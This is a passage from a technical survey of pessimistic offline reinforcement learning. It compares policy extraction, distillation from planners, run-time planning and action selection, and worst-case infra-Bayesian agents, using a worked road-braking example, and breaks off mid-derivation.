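The advantage estimate can also reintroduce optimism. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) has no critic for actions, so it estimates the advantage as $V(s')-V(s)$, the change in state value over the logged transition. If the environment is random, this estimate credits the action for good luck. A pessimistic $V$ wouldn't correct the error, because the next state may be both lucky and well covered by the data.

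The second objective moves the policy's action uphill on the critic while keeping it near the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q^-\big(s,\mu_\pi(s)\big)+\kappa\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

$\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the copying term. This objective uses the slope of $Q^-$ with respect to the action, so a penalty that rises toward unfamiliar actions pushes the policy back toward familiar ones, while a penalty that is constant across actions has zero slope and no effect. Because the policy can move to actions that are not in the dataset, it depends more on the penalty being accurate for those actions.

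In 2024, Park and colleagues compared these two objectives in 16 settings (eight environments, each with two ways of learning values). Value gradient plus copying matched or beat weighted regression in 15 of them. On data from exploratory policies for a simulated walking robot, it averaged about 190, compared with about 95 for weighted regression. Weighted regression did better only on a robot-arm task with camera images, where it scored 23 and value gradient plus copying scored 20. None of the value functions contained an uncertainty penalty, so these results concern how much of a value function reaches the policy. An objective that passes more of the penalty to the policy will also pass on more of the value function's errors.

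The comparison did not lead everyone to use the same method. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) still treats the value gradient as standard, alongside choosing the best of several sampled actions at run time. However, *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) notes that the gradient method is hard to extend to diffusion and flow-matching policies, which build an action from noise in many small steps.

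Lin and colleagues measured how far both kinds of training move a policy from the data. They started three policies from the same weights and counted actions outside a region that should contain about 95% of a copying policy's actions. The share of actions outside it was 6.8% for pure copying, 16.8% for value maximization with a copying term and 31.3% for weighted regression. Weighted regression copies only logged actions, but it favors rare ones with high estimated advantages, and these can fall outside the region.

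The third objective is supervised copying of a planner:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{plan}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

$B$ is a store of states on which the planner has run, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an asymmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. *GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) trains one network in the direction shown, which discourages it from ruling out anything the planner might do, and another in the reverse direction, which concentrates it on the planner's most likely actions. In either direction, the network learns the planner's choices but not the scores behind them. If the planner chose to brake, the target is the same whether accelerating scored slightly or disastrously lower, so training puts no extra weight on avoiding the disastrous mistake.

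Stored targets can also go out of date. In GEM-MPC, the model and values keep changing as the agent gathers experience, so the method copies a stored plan only if its action still looks at least as good as the network's own. By the end of training, only about 20% of stored plans passed this test. GEM-MPC learns online and has no uncertainty penalty. An offline user can avoid most of the problem by finishing training the model and value function first, then running the planner on every state in $B$.

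*Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023) combines a penalty with distillation. Its planner subtracts $\beta u(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $u$ measures disagreement within an ensemble, and stops a rollout when $u$ passes a threshold. The method then trains a policy on the planning objective at batches of stored states. Li and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. But the proof assumes that the planner uses the true dynamics and that the policy adopts the planner's exact solution in every state, so it doesn't establish how the trained policy behaves in states where the planner was never run.

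Their experiments on a hopping robot are more encouraging. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.7 reduced the model's error on the states that the robot went on to visit. The policy acted without computing $u$, so some of the planner's caution carried over. However, the robot was learning online. The new states it reached joined the training data, so later rounds could train the policy on them, which can't happen when a policy is extracted offline.

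### How copying errors build up

States outside the training set matter only if the policy reaches them. In a long episode, small errors can take even a very accurate copy of the planner to states the planner would not have visited.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let an episode have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that, on the states the expert visits, the copy picks a different action with average probability $\epsilon$. The copy follows the expert's path until its first mistake, and the chance that it makes any mistake during the episode is at most $T\epsilon$. After that it may be in states where it has no training, and the rest of the episode can cost at most $T$. So the extra cost is at most

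$$T\epsilon\times T=T^2\epsilon.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the copy errs in at most 10% of episodes, but its average return can fall by as much as 10 out of a possible 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth of this loss with the number of steps to the copy's inability to recover after an error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost when the copy has a low error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits *itself*. The extra cost is at most $u_{\max}T\epsilon$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

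Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this by running the copy, recording the states it reaches, asking the expert what to do in each, and retraining on everything collected so far. The expert can be a planner, as it was when they trained a classifier to play the video game Super Mario Bros. A pessimistic planner seems ideal for this role because it can supply unlimited answers, but finding the right states is difficult offline. The copy can run only in the learned model, so DAgger would collect the states that the model generates and miss those that occur only in reality.

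The quadratic bound is not the last word. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert and a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes it, they bound the loss in return by a constant times

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of expert episodes and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the episode doesn't appear. The result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as most networks do, so a longer episode also provides more evidence about them. If the total reward can grow with the number of steps, then $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly. In their experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's normalized loss did not get worse as episodes got longer.

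This weakens the general claim that copying must fail over long episodes, but it is hard to apply to offline distillation. A network may be too small to represent what a planner does by searching. The $n$ episodes must also come from the expert acting in the real environment, but an offline planner has acted only in the model.

Continuous actions can make this problem much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some control problems, when a smooth, deterministic policy imitates a smooth, deterministic expert, the ratio of its error when run to its error on the expert's data grows exponentially with episode length. These systems are stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. In one simulation, ordinary imitation eventually did worse than applying no control at all. The proof covers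 every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. But Simchowitz and colleagues find that diffusion policies do better, that committing to several actions at a time helps further, and that expert data with enough spread can prevent the problem. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, so an accurate model could help, at least where it is accurate.

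### Braking or accelerating at X

In the road example, a policy that takes the known road, which the planner scored at 4, reaches the unseen slippery stretch X with probability 0.05.

At X the agent can accelerate or brake. No rollout goes there, but the ensemble still produces predictions for X if someone runs the planner from it. Suppose it predicts a value of 8 for accelerating, with $u=1.4$, and 5 for braking, with $u=0.1$. With $\lambda=20$, the scores are

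$$8-20\times1.4=-20\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5-20\times0.1=3,$$

so the planner brakes. A network copied from the planner has targets only from ordinary stretches of road, where accelerating was the right choice, and suppose that it accelerates at X too. The true values are $-20$ for accelerating and 4 for braking. The network therefore does the worst that any policy can do at X, and its expected return is the 4.7 computed earlier. The planner's is

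$$0.95\times6+0.05\times4=5.9.$$

Both are above the bound of 4. The network still satisfies the guarantee but no longer behaves cautiously, and checking only whether its average return meets the bound would not reveal this.

The bound based on extraction gaps does reflect the mistake. The gap at X is $3-(-20)=23$, and the policy reaches X with probability 0.05, so the bound is $4-0.05\times23=2.85$. This is lower than MOPO's bound because it subtracts the loss at X from a score that the penalty on the road had already lowered to account for that loss.

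The planner's advantage at X depends on the two actions having different penalties. The table shows its choice under other assumptions about $u$.

| $u$ at X | Score for accelerating | Score for braking | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 for accelerating, 0.1 for braking | −20 | 3 | Brake |
| 0.5 for both | −2 | −5 | Accelerate |
| 1.4 for both | −20 | −23 | Accelerate |
| 0 for both | 8 | 5 | Accelerate |

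When $u$ is 0.5 for both actions, the planner accelerates because the model predicts a higher value for accelerating. Raising both penalties to 1.4 makes both scores valid lower bounds on the true values, but the planner still accelerates. In the last row, the ensemble makes a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. The agent would do better with the planner than with the network only in the first row. In the other rows, even a network that copied the planner perfectly would accelerate.

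All of this assumes that the penalty on the road itself is correct. If the ensemble misses the 5% risk entirely and gives $u=0$ there, the road's score rises to 6. That score is too high for both agents, but only by 0.1 for the planner, which earns 5.9, compared with 1.3 for the network, which earns 4.7. Caution at X is therefore most valuable when the penalty on the way there was too small.

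## The case for keeping the value function or planner at run time

At X, the planner braked, but the copied network, which had no training target there, accelerated. The planner could work out what to do on arrival, so an obvious response is to deploy it. A penalty computed at run time applies to the agent's current state, so nobody has to guess which states the policy will reach. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reflect-then-Plan* that a policy that reacts only to the current state may act poorly in unexpected ones. They found that adding planning at run time significantly improved learned policies.

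A run-time planner that keeps the ensemble of dynamics models can measure how much the models disagree in any state, but an agent that keeps only a critic cannot measure this and has to rely on values extrapolated from training.

### Planning afresh at every step

*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) describes an offline planner called MOPP. Before deployment, MOPP trains an ensemble of dynamics models, several cloned policies (networks that imitate the actions in the data) and a critic $Q_b$ that estimates the behavior policy's return. At each real step, it does the following.

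1. Start a rollout in the current state. Sample several actions from a cloned policy, with more random variation than the policy itself would have, and take the one with the highest $Q_b$.
2. Predict the reward and next state, and record how far apart the models' predictions $f_i$ are: $U=\max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\|^2$.
3. Continue for $H$ steps (between 2 and 10 in the benchmark tests). Add up the predicted rewards and the behavior policy's estimated value in the last state. Call the total $R$.
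4. Generate 100 or 1,000 rollouts like this, and discard any in which $U$ passes a threshold at any step. If fewer than 20% of the rollouts remain, put back the least uncertain ones until 20% do.
5. Average the first actions $a^n$ of the remaining rollouts, giving more weight to those with high returns:
$$a=\frac{\sum_n e^{\eta R_n}a^n}{\sum_n e^{\eta R_n}}.$$
6. Carry out this action, observe the new state and start again.

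The uncertainty check in step 4 now runs in every state the agent visits. But it compares rollouts with one another and always keeps some of them. Suppose that at X the cloned policies mostly propose accelerating, so only 5 of 100 rollouts brake, and only those 5 pass the check. MOPP has to keep 20 rollouts, so it puts back 15 that accelerate. The model predicts a return of 8 for accelerating and 5 for braking. With $\eta=1$, the accelerating rollouts then get 98% of the weight, and the agent accelerates although the ensemble had detected the danger. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their tests, pruning stopped working when they made the proposals so varied that most rollouts were uncertain.

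Subtracting a penalty from each rollout's return would avoid this. The scores at X would be $-20$ for accelerating and 3 for braking, so the five braking rollouts would get practically all the weight. LOOP, another planner, does something similar. According to Jeong and colleagues, it penalizes the variance of the values that the ensemble predicts.

A planner checks only $H$ steps ahead, whether it prunes or penalizes. MOPP estimates returns beyond that point with the behavior policy's value function, which includes no penalty. The averaged action in step 5 also goes unchecked, because it may not appear in any rollout. For example, if half of the good rollouts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average leads into the obstacle.

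MOPP's benchmark results depend heavily on the data. Zhan and colleagues compared it with MOPO on 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, using a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. MOPO averaged 37 both on the six datasets from a partly trained policy, with or without added expert episodes, and on the six with random or highly varied behavior. MOPP averaged 75 on the first group and 21 on the second. The first group includes the hopping-robot dataset on which MOPO scored only 24, and MOPP scored 95 there.

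These comparisons don't isolate the effect of planning at run time, because MOPP also uses cloned policies to guide it and MOPO does not. A fairer baseline is MOPP's own cloned policy. Planning raised that policy's score from 16 to 81 on one walking dataset, but only from 30 to 32 on a hopping dataset of the same type.

A run-time planner also lets the user change what it checks for without retraining. MOPP is a modified version of MBOP, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, tested on a cart that balances a pole. After training, they added a penalty for crossing the middle of the track, and the cart stayed on its side while still scoring above 750, compared with a best score of about 846 without the restriction. When they limited the torso height of a walking robot, MBOP kept the torso within the limit only about 80% of the time. A user could adjust an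 uncertainty threshold in the same way, whereas a distilled network would need new targets and more training.

### Correcting the policy where it is

Park and colleagues propose two simpler methods that need no dynamics model. Both keep a trained critic $Q$ fixed and use it to improve the policy in the states reached after deployment.

On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the action $a$ that the policy proposes and moves it in the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest:

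$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The step size $\beta$ controls how far the action moves. The policy network stays the same, and the change takes one line of code.

Test-time training (TTT) changes the network. It continues to train the policy on a mixture of states from the dataset and states that the policy has visited since deployment, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q\big(s,\mu_\pi(s)\big)-\omega\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

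As before, $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action. $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy before deployment, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the new policy has to resemble it. TTT doesn't use any new rewards. It resembles DAgger with a critic in place of the expert, and the deployed policy itself finds the right states to train on. But TTT can only train on a state that the policy has already reached, so it does nothing for the first visit to X, whereas OPEX acts on that visit.

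Park and colleagues compared OPEX and TTT with the unmodified policy and with a policy that picks the best of 16 sampled actions. On eight tasks, including mazes, a kitchen robot and several walking robots, OPEX and TTT did better on many, often by a wide margin. This supports the idea that a critic still contains useful information about the states a policy encounters after deployment. It is weaker evidence about pessimism, because the critic had no uncertainty penalty and the study measured average performance.

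Tuning OPEX's step size is also a problem for offline use. The step size ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen tasks to 1 on two of the walking and running tasks, and someone with only a fixed dataset can't try several values in the real environment to see which works.

Following the critic's slope can make a policy more reckless. Let the action at X be a number from $-1$ (brake fully) to 1 (accelerate fully), and suppose the policy proposes 0.2. A critic that learned on ordinary road, where faster was better, might have a slope of 2 at X. With $\beta=0.3$, OPEX changes the action to

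$$0.2+0.3\times 2=0.8.$$

A slope of $-2$ would have changed the action to $-0.4$, which is moderate braking. But neither the critic nor the policy was trained at X, so there is no particular reason to expect the slope to have the right sign. An error that makes the slope steeper also makes the shift larger, and OPEX has no term that keeps the action near the policy's original choice. TTT has such a term, which limits how much the shift can help or harm.

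### Choosing among a cloned policy's actions

Lin and colleagues, writing in August 2026, make the most direct case against putting values into the policy at all. Their policy network $q$ only imitates the data, and the critic never influences its training. After deployment, the network proposes $N$ actions and the agent takes the one that the critic ranks highest:

$$\pi(s)=\underset{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}}{\arg\max}\ Q(s,a),\qquad a_i\sim q(\cdot\mid s).$$

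Their main reason is that a policy trained against a critic moves toward actions that the critic overrates, and offline there are no new data to correct the critic afterwards. Their measurements of actions outside the range typical of the data fit this account, since the share was between two and five times as high for the critic-guided policies as for the cloned one. (The measurements come from one task, in which a four-legged robot plays football, and the test looks at actions in only two dimensions. Lin and colleagues themselves say it is not a formal test of whether actions are outside the data.)

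A more pessimistic critic does not necessarily solve the problem. In their experiment with conservative Q-learning, the penalty weight that kept actions closest to the data did not give the most success. They infer that a single training objective is poorly suited to both keeping actions close to the data and choosing the ones that succeed, so they use the cloned policy for the first and the critic for the second.

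The main experiment covers 30 tasks, five in each of six simulated environments, in which a robot has to reach a given goal. Most of the comparisons use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from actions in the data and gives more weight to the better ones. With an IQL critic, average success was 47.89% for a policy trained against the critic and 68.49% for selection among cloned actions. The table gives success rates in percent and includes, for comparison, a plain Q-learning critic, which has no special protection against overrating unfamiliar actions.

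| Environment | Cloned policy alone | Policy trained against IQL critic | Cloned actions, IQL critic chooses | Cloned actions, plain critic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| Humanoid in a maze | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| Ant playing football | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Moving two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Arranging a scene | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |
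| Average | 14 | 48 | 68 | 61 |

The puzzle accounts for almost half of the average gain. Lin and colleagues also used it to test how much of the improvement depends on keeping the critic out of the policy's training. When the IQL critic chose among actions from the policy it had helped train, success rose from 32% with one action to 72% with four. The purely cloned policy peaked at 78%, with 16 actions. So most of the gain came from comparing actions at run time, and much less from cloning.

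Adding candidates helps only up to a point. On the two-cube tasks, success went from 5% with one action to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. Picking at random among 32 cloned actions gave only 7%, so the critic's ranking was clearly responsible for the improvement. Lin and colleagues attribute the later decline to unusual actions that the critic overrates. About 5% of a cloned policy's own actions fall outside a region designed to contain 95% of them. The chance that at least one candidate does so is

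$$1-0.95^N,$$

which is 19% for four candidates and 81% for 32. This is the one-state selection problem again, since the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

The best $N$ therefore depends on the task, and Lin and colleagues chose it for each task using average results over five training runs. An offline user couldn't do this, so 68.49% is probably somewhat better than such a user would get. On four of the 30 tasks, the best number of candidates for the IQL critic was one, so ranking candidates with it didn't help.

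Park and colleagues had earlier found much less favorable results for this kind of selection. It scored lower than value gradient plus copying in 13 of their 16 settings and higher in only one. The difference may come from how the proposed actions were generated. Park and colleagues sampled them from a single bell-shaped distribution around one average action. Lin and colleagues used a flow-matching network, which can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. If some actions in the data go left and others go right, a single bell curve puts many of its proposals in between.

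### Where the caution comes from

Selection with the plain critic averaged 61%, compared with 48% for the policy trained against the IQL critic. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that their method has little need for a pessimistic critic, because the critic only has to rank actions that resemble the data. The results are weak evidence for keeping a pessimistic value function at run time, since most of the protection came from the cloned policy.

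Drawing every candidate from a network that imitates the data doesn't fully protect against a critic's errors, and the critic can still make results worse. On three of the five humanoid maze tasks, selecting candidates with the plain critic never succeeded, while the cloned policy alone succeeded 2% to 13% of the time.

MBOP also gets its caution from imitation, since it has no uncertainty penalty and samples its rollouts close to a cloned policy. When Argenson and Dulac-Arnold replaced the cloned policy with random noise, the average return on one running-robot dataset fell from 12,851 to $-334$. On a four-legged robot, the two versions did equally well with 500,000 steps of data (995 and 994 out of about 1,000), but with 5,000 steps the cloned version scored 974 and the noise version 562. So a planner can sometimes work without cloned proposals, but not reliably, especially when data are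 scarce.

A cloned policy is itself a network that has to extrapolate in unfamiliar states. Suppose that at X it proposes braking 5% of the time and accelerating otherwise. The agent samples several proposals and scores them with the ensemble's penalized values, which are 3 for braking and $-20$ for accelerating, so it brakes whenever braking is among the candidates. With four candidates, this happens 19% of the time, and the expected return of the whole trip is 4.9. With 32 candidates, it happens 81% of the time, and the expected return is 5.7, close to the planner's 5.9.

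More candidates help at X because the rare action is the safe one. They hurt on the two-cube tasks, if Lin and colleagues are right, because the critic overrated the rare actions there. The effect depends on the values used to rank the candidates. With a critic that had never learned about the danger and valued accelerating at 8 and braking at 5, the agent at X would accelerate almost every time, however many candidates it had.

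The argument for run-time checks is therefore much stronger for an agent that measures uncertainty again in each state than for one that relies on a critic. Even then, the new measurement helps only if the dangerous action gets a larger penalty than the safe one, as in the first version of the road example.

### Computation and delay

The time these methods take per decision varies by a factor of more than a thousand, as the table shows using times converted from published speeds. The tests used different hardware (the MOPP test used no graphics processor), and the figures for MBOP and MOPP include simulator time.

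| Test | Method | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, moving two cubes | Cloned policy | 0.31 ms |
| | Critic chooses among 2 to 32 actions | about 0.5 ms |
| Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, walking robot | Cloned policy | 2.8 ms |
| | MBOP, 4 steps ahead | 9.4 ms |
| | MBOP, 16 steps ahead | 25 ms |
| Zhan and colleagues, walking robot | MOPP, 4 steps ahead | 370 ms |
| | MOPP, 16 steps ahead | 670 ms |

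A graphics processor can generate and score all the candidates in parallel, so selecting from 32 takes no longer than selecting from two. Memory use rose from about 350 to 550 megabytes. For most robots, the extra memory would hardly be a reason to leave the critic out.

Planning is slower because the simulated steps must be computed one after another. MOPP's two or three decisions per second may be enough for some industrial processes, but not for a robot that has to catch itself as it falls. Planning 16 steps ahead instead of 4 also raised the average return in that test only from 3,885 to 4,000.

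Slow decisions also make the agent slow to test before deployment. Estimating a policy's return in the penalized model requires many episodes. At MOPP's speed with 4 steps, an episode of 1,000 decisions takes about six minutes, and a hundred episodes take ten hours. A distilled network could finish the same test in minutes.

A cloned network can speed up planning without replacing it. In Serra-Gomez and Moerland's GEM-MPC, networks trained on the planner's past choices suggest new plans, and the planner still makes the final decision. But when a controller has to act at high frequency, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold recommend distilling the planner into a policy like those of MOPO and MOReL. Distillation again leaves the agent without a check at run time.

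## Infra-Bayesian agents and worst-case choice

The run-time planners above use an ensemble to estimate how uncertain each step of a plan is. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that instead apply the maximin rule to a whole set of models. Vanessa Kosoy originated almost all of the theory's ideas, and Diffractor presented them in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

The theory addresses a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and shifts weight toward the ones that predict well. The standard guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Diffractor argues that an agent in the real world cannot satisfy this assumption, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than it is.

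Such an agent may still learn some facts about its environment. Suppose every second bit in a sequence is 0 and the other bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include the rule about the zeros without specifying the other bits.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

The simplest infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, and at most 25 are red, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. The agent has no basis for saying that one member is more likely than another, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

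The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ is its expected value under the least favorable member:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\min_{P\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

A bet that pays 1 if the next ball is red has a lower expectation of 0, and the same bet on black has a lower expectation of 0.75.

For an agent that acts, the distribution over histories (sequences of actions and observations) also depends on its policy $\pi$. A hypothesis therefore gives a credal set $\Psi(\pi)$ for each policy, and the agent solves

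$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\Psi(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[f],$$

where $f$ is now the return of a history. Diffractor uses the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst member. The real environment need not be hostile, and if it isn't, the agent does better than the minimum.

The agent chooses a whole policy in advance, with an action for every possible history, and this can give a different result from choosing each action when the time comes. In Diffractor's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 on tails, whatever the agent says, but on heads it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

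When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", because this helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The table gives the expected reward for each answer the agent might give on heads.

| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

So the best deterministic policy is to say "tails" every time.

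### Updating without changing the plan

Suppose the coin shows heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so an ordinary update leaves both in the set. From here, answering "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while answering "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

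The ordinary update has dropped some relevant information. The agent's plan for tails would have earned it more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS, so it can better afford a loss on heads in COPY. Infra-Bayesian agents keep track of this by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure, a pair $(kP,b)$ that assigns $f$ the value

$$k\,\mathbb{E}_P[f]+b.$$

$P$ is a probability distribution over histories, $k\ge0$ is a scale, and $b\ge0$ is an offset. Before any observations, $k=1$ and $b=0$. When the agent makes an observation, let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit it and 0 for the rest. The update is

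$$(kP,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \Big(kP_L,\ \ b+k\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-L)\,g\big]\Big).$$

$P_L$ is the part of $P$ on the remaining histories, and $g$ is the return the agent's plan would have earned on the ruled-out histories. The second term adds the value of the ruled-out histories to the offset.

After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5. COPY has an offset of 0.5, because the plan would have earned 1 on tails, and REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.25. "Heads" is now worth $0.5+0.5=1$ in COPY and $0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still says "tails". Diffractor calls this property dynamic consistency.

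A final step subtracts one constant from all the values and divides them by another, so that a return of 0 on every remaining history has a lower expectation of 0 and a return of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. This doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. If the hypothesis contains a single distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. The agent stores a finite list of affine measures, enough to determine every lower expectation it needs. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, samples an action from the one with the highest value, and updates the measures. It works only on stateless problems, in which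 its actions do not lead to new situations.

The first test had two slot machines whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent knew only that the first machine's chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of endpoints from these ranges, and some of those chose the first machine. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

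The next test was a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. An open box always holds 1. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, taking only the closed box is worth $10p$ on average, and taking both is worth $11-10p$. The agent took one box when $p$ was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. The test did not involve learning, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

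The most informative test included a trap. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to this. The table gives results for agents that always took the action they rated highest. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world.

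| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. Its caution also led to high regret when nearly all worlds were safe. Each pull of the worse machine there adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times.

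The agent was robust because its designers had included the risky worlds in its set of hypotheses. The experiment doesn't show how it would handle a danger missing from every hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks for future work.

### The penalty as a worst case over models

MOPO's penalty is closely related to the maximin rule. At each state and action, the distributions within distance $u(s,a)$ of the learned one form a credal set. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all dynamics $T'$ that stay within this distance everywhere:

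$$d\big(T'(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

The proof of MOPO's lower bound uses only one fact about the true dynamics, their distance from the learned ones, so the bound holds for every member of $\mathcal{U}$. If the penalty is admissible, the true dynamics are also in $\mathcal{U}$, and

$$J_{\tilde M}(\pi)\ \le\ \min_{T'\in\mathcal{U}}J_{T'}(\pi)\ \le\ J_M(\pi).$$

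The penalized return is thus a lower bound on the worst case over models, which is itself a lower bound on the real return.

The first of these inequalities can be loose. With $u=0.1$ on the known road, a model in the set can move at most 0.05 of the probability to a state worth $-20$. The exact worst case is therefore 4.7, as computed earlier, while the penalized score is 4.

More generally, suppose the model predicts a single next state worth $v$, values range from $-c$ to $c$, and there is no discounting. The penalized score is $v-cu$, and the exact worst case is

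$$v-\frac{u}{2}(v+c).$$

The penalty therefore subtracts $\frac{u}{2}(c-v)$ too much, and this excess grows with $u$, so it can change which option ranks first. If the shortcut also leads to a single predicted outcome, worth 10 with $u=0.35$, its exact worst case is $0.825\times10+0.175\times(-20)=4.75$. This is slightly better than the road's 4.7, but the penalized scores ranked the road first, with 4 against the shortcut's 3. So a planner with MOPO's penalty and a maximin planner can choose different routes from the same model and the same error estimates.

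$\mathcal{U}$ limits the error at each state and action separately. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead limit the average error on the data. They start with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models and find the one, $\hat P$, that makes the observed transitions most likely. They then keep every candidate close enough to it:

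$$\mathcal{M}_D=\left\{P\in\mathcal{M}:\ \mathbb{E}_D\left[TV\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\right]\le\xi\right\}.$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over the dataset, and $\xi$ is a tolerance that shrinks as the data grow. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest worst-case return over $\mathcal{M}_D$.

A model in this set can differ greatly from $\hat P$ on state-action pairs that are rare in the data. With $\xi=0.0001$, its distance from $\hat P$ can be at most about 0.014 on a pair that makes up half the data, but up to 0.1 on a pair that makes up 1% of it. For a pair that never appears, only the choice of $\mathcal{M}$ restricts what the model predicts.

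The proof of the guarantee starts like that of MOPO's main theorem, with the worst-case return over $\mathcal{M}_D$, written $\hat J$, in place of the penalized return. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the set underrates $\pi^*$. With rewards between 0 and 1, Uehara and Sun show that, with probability $1-\delta$, this is at most a constant times

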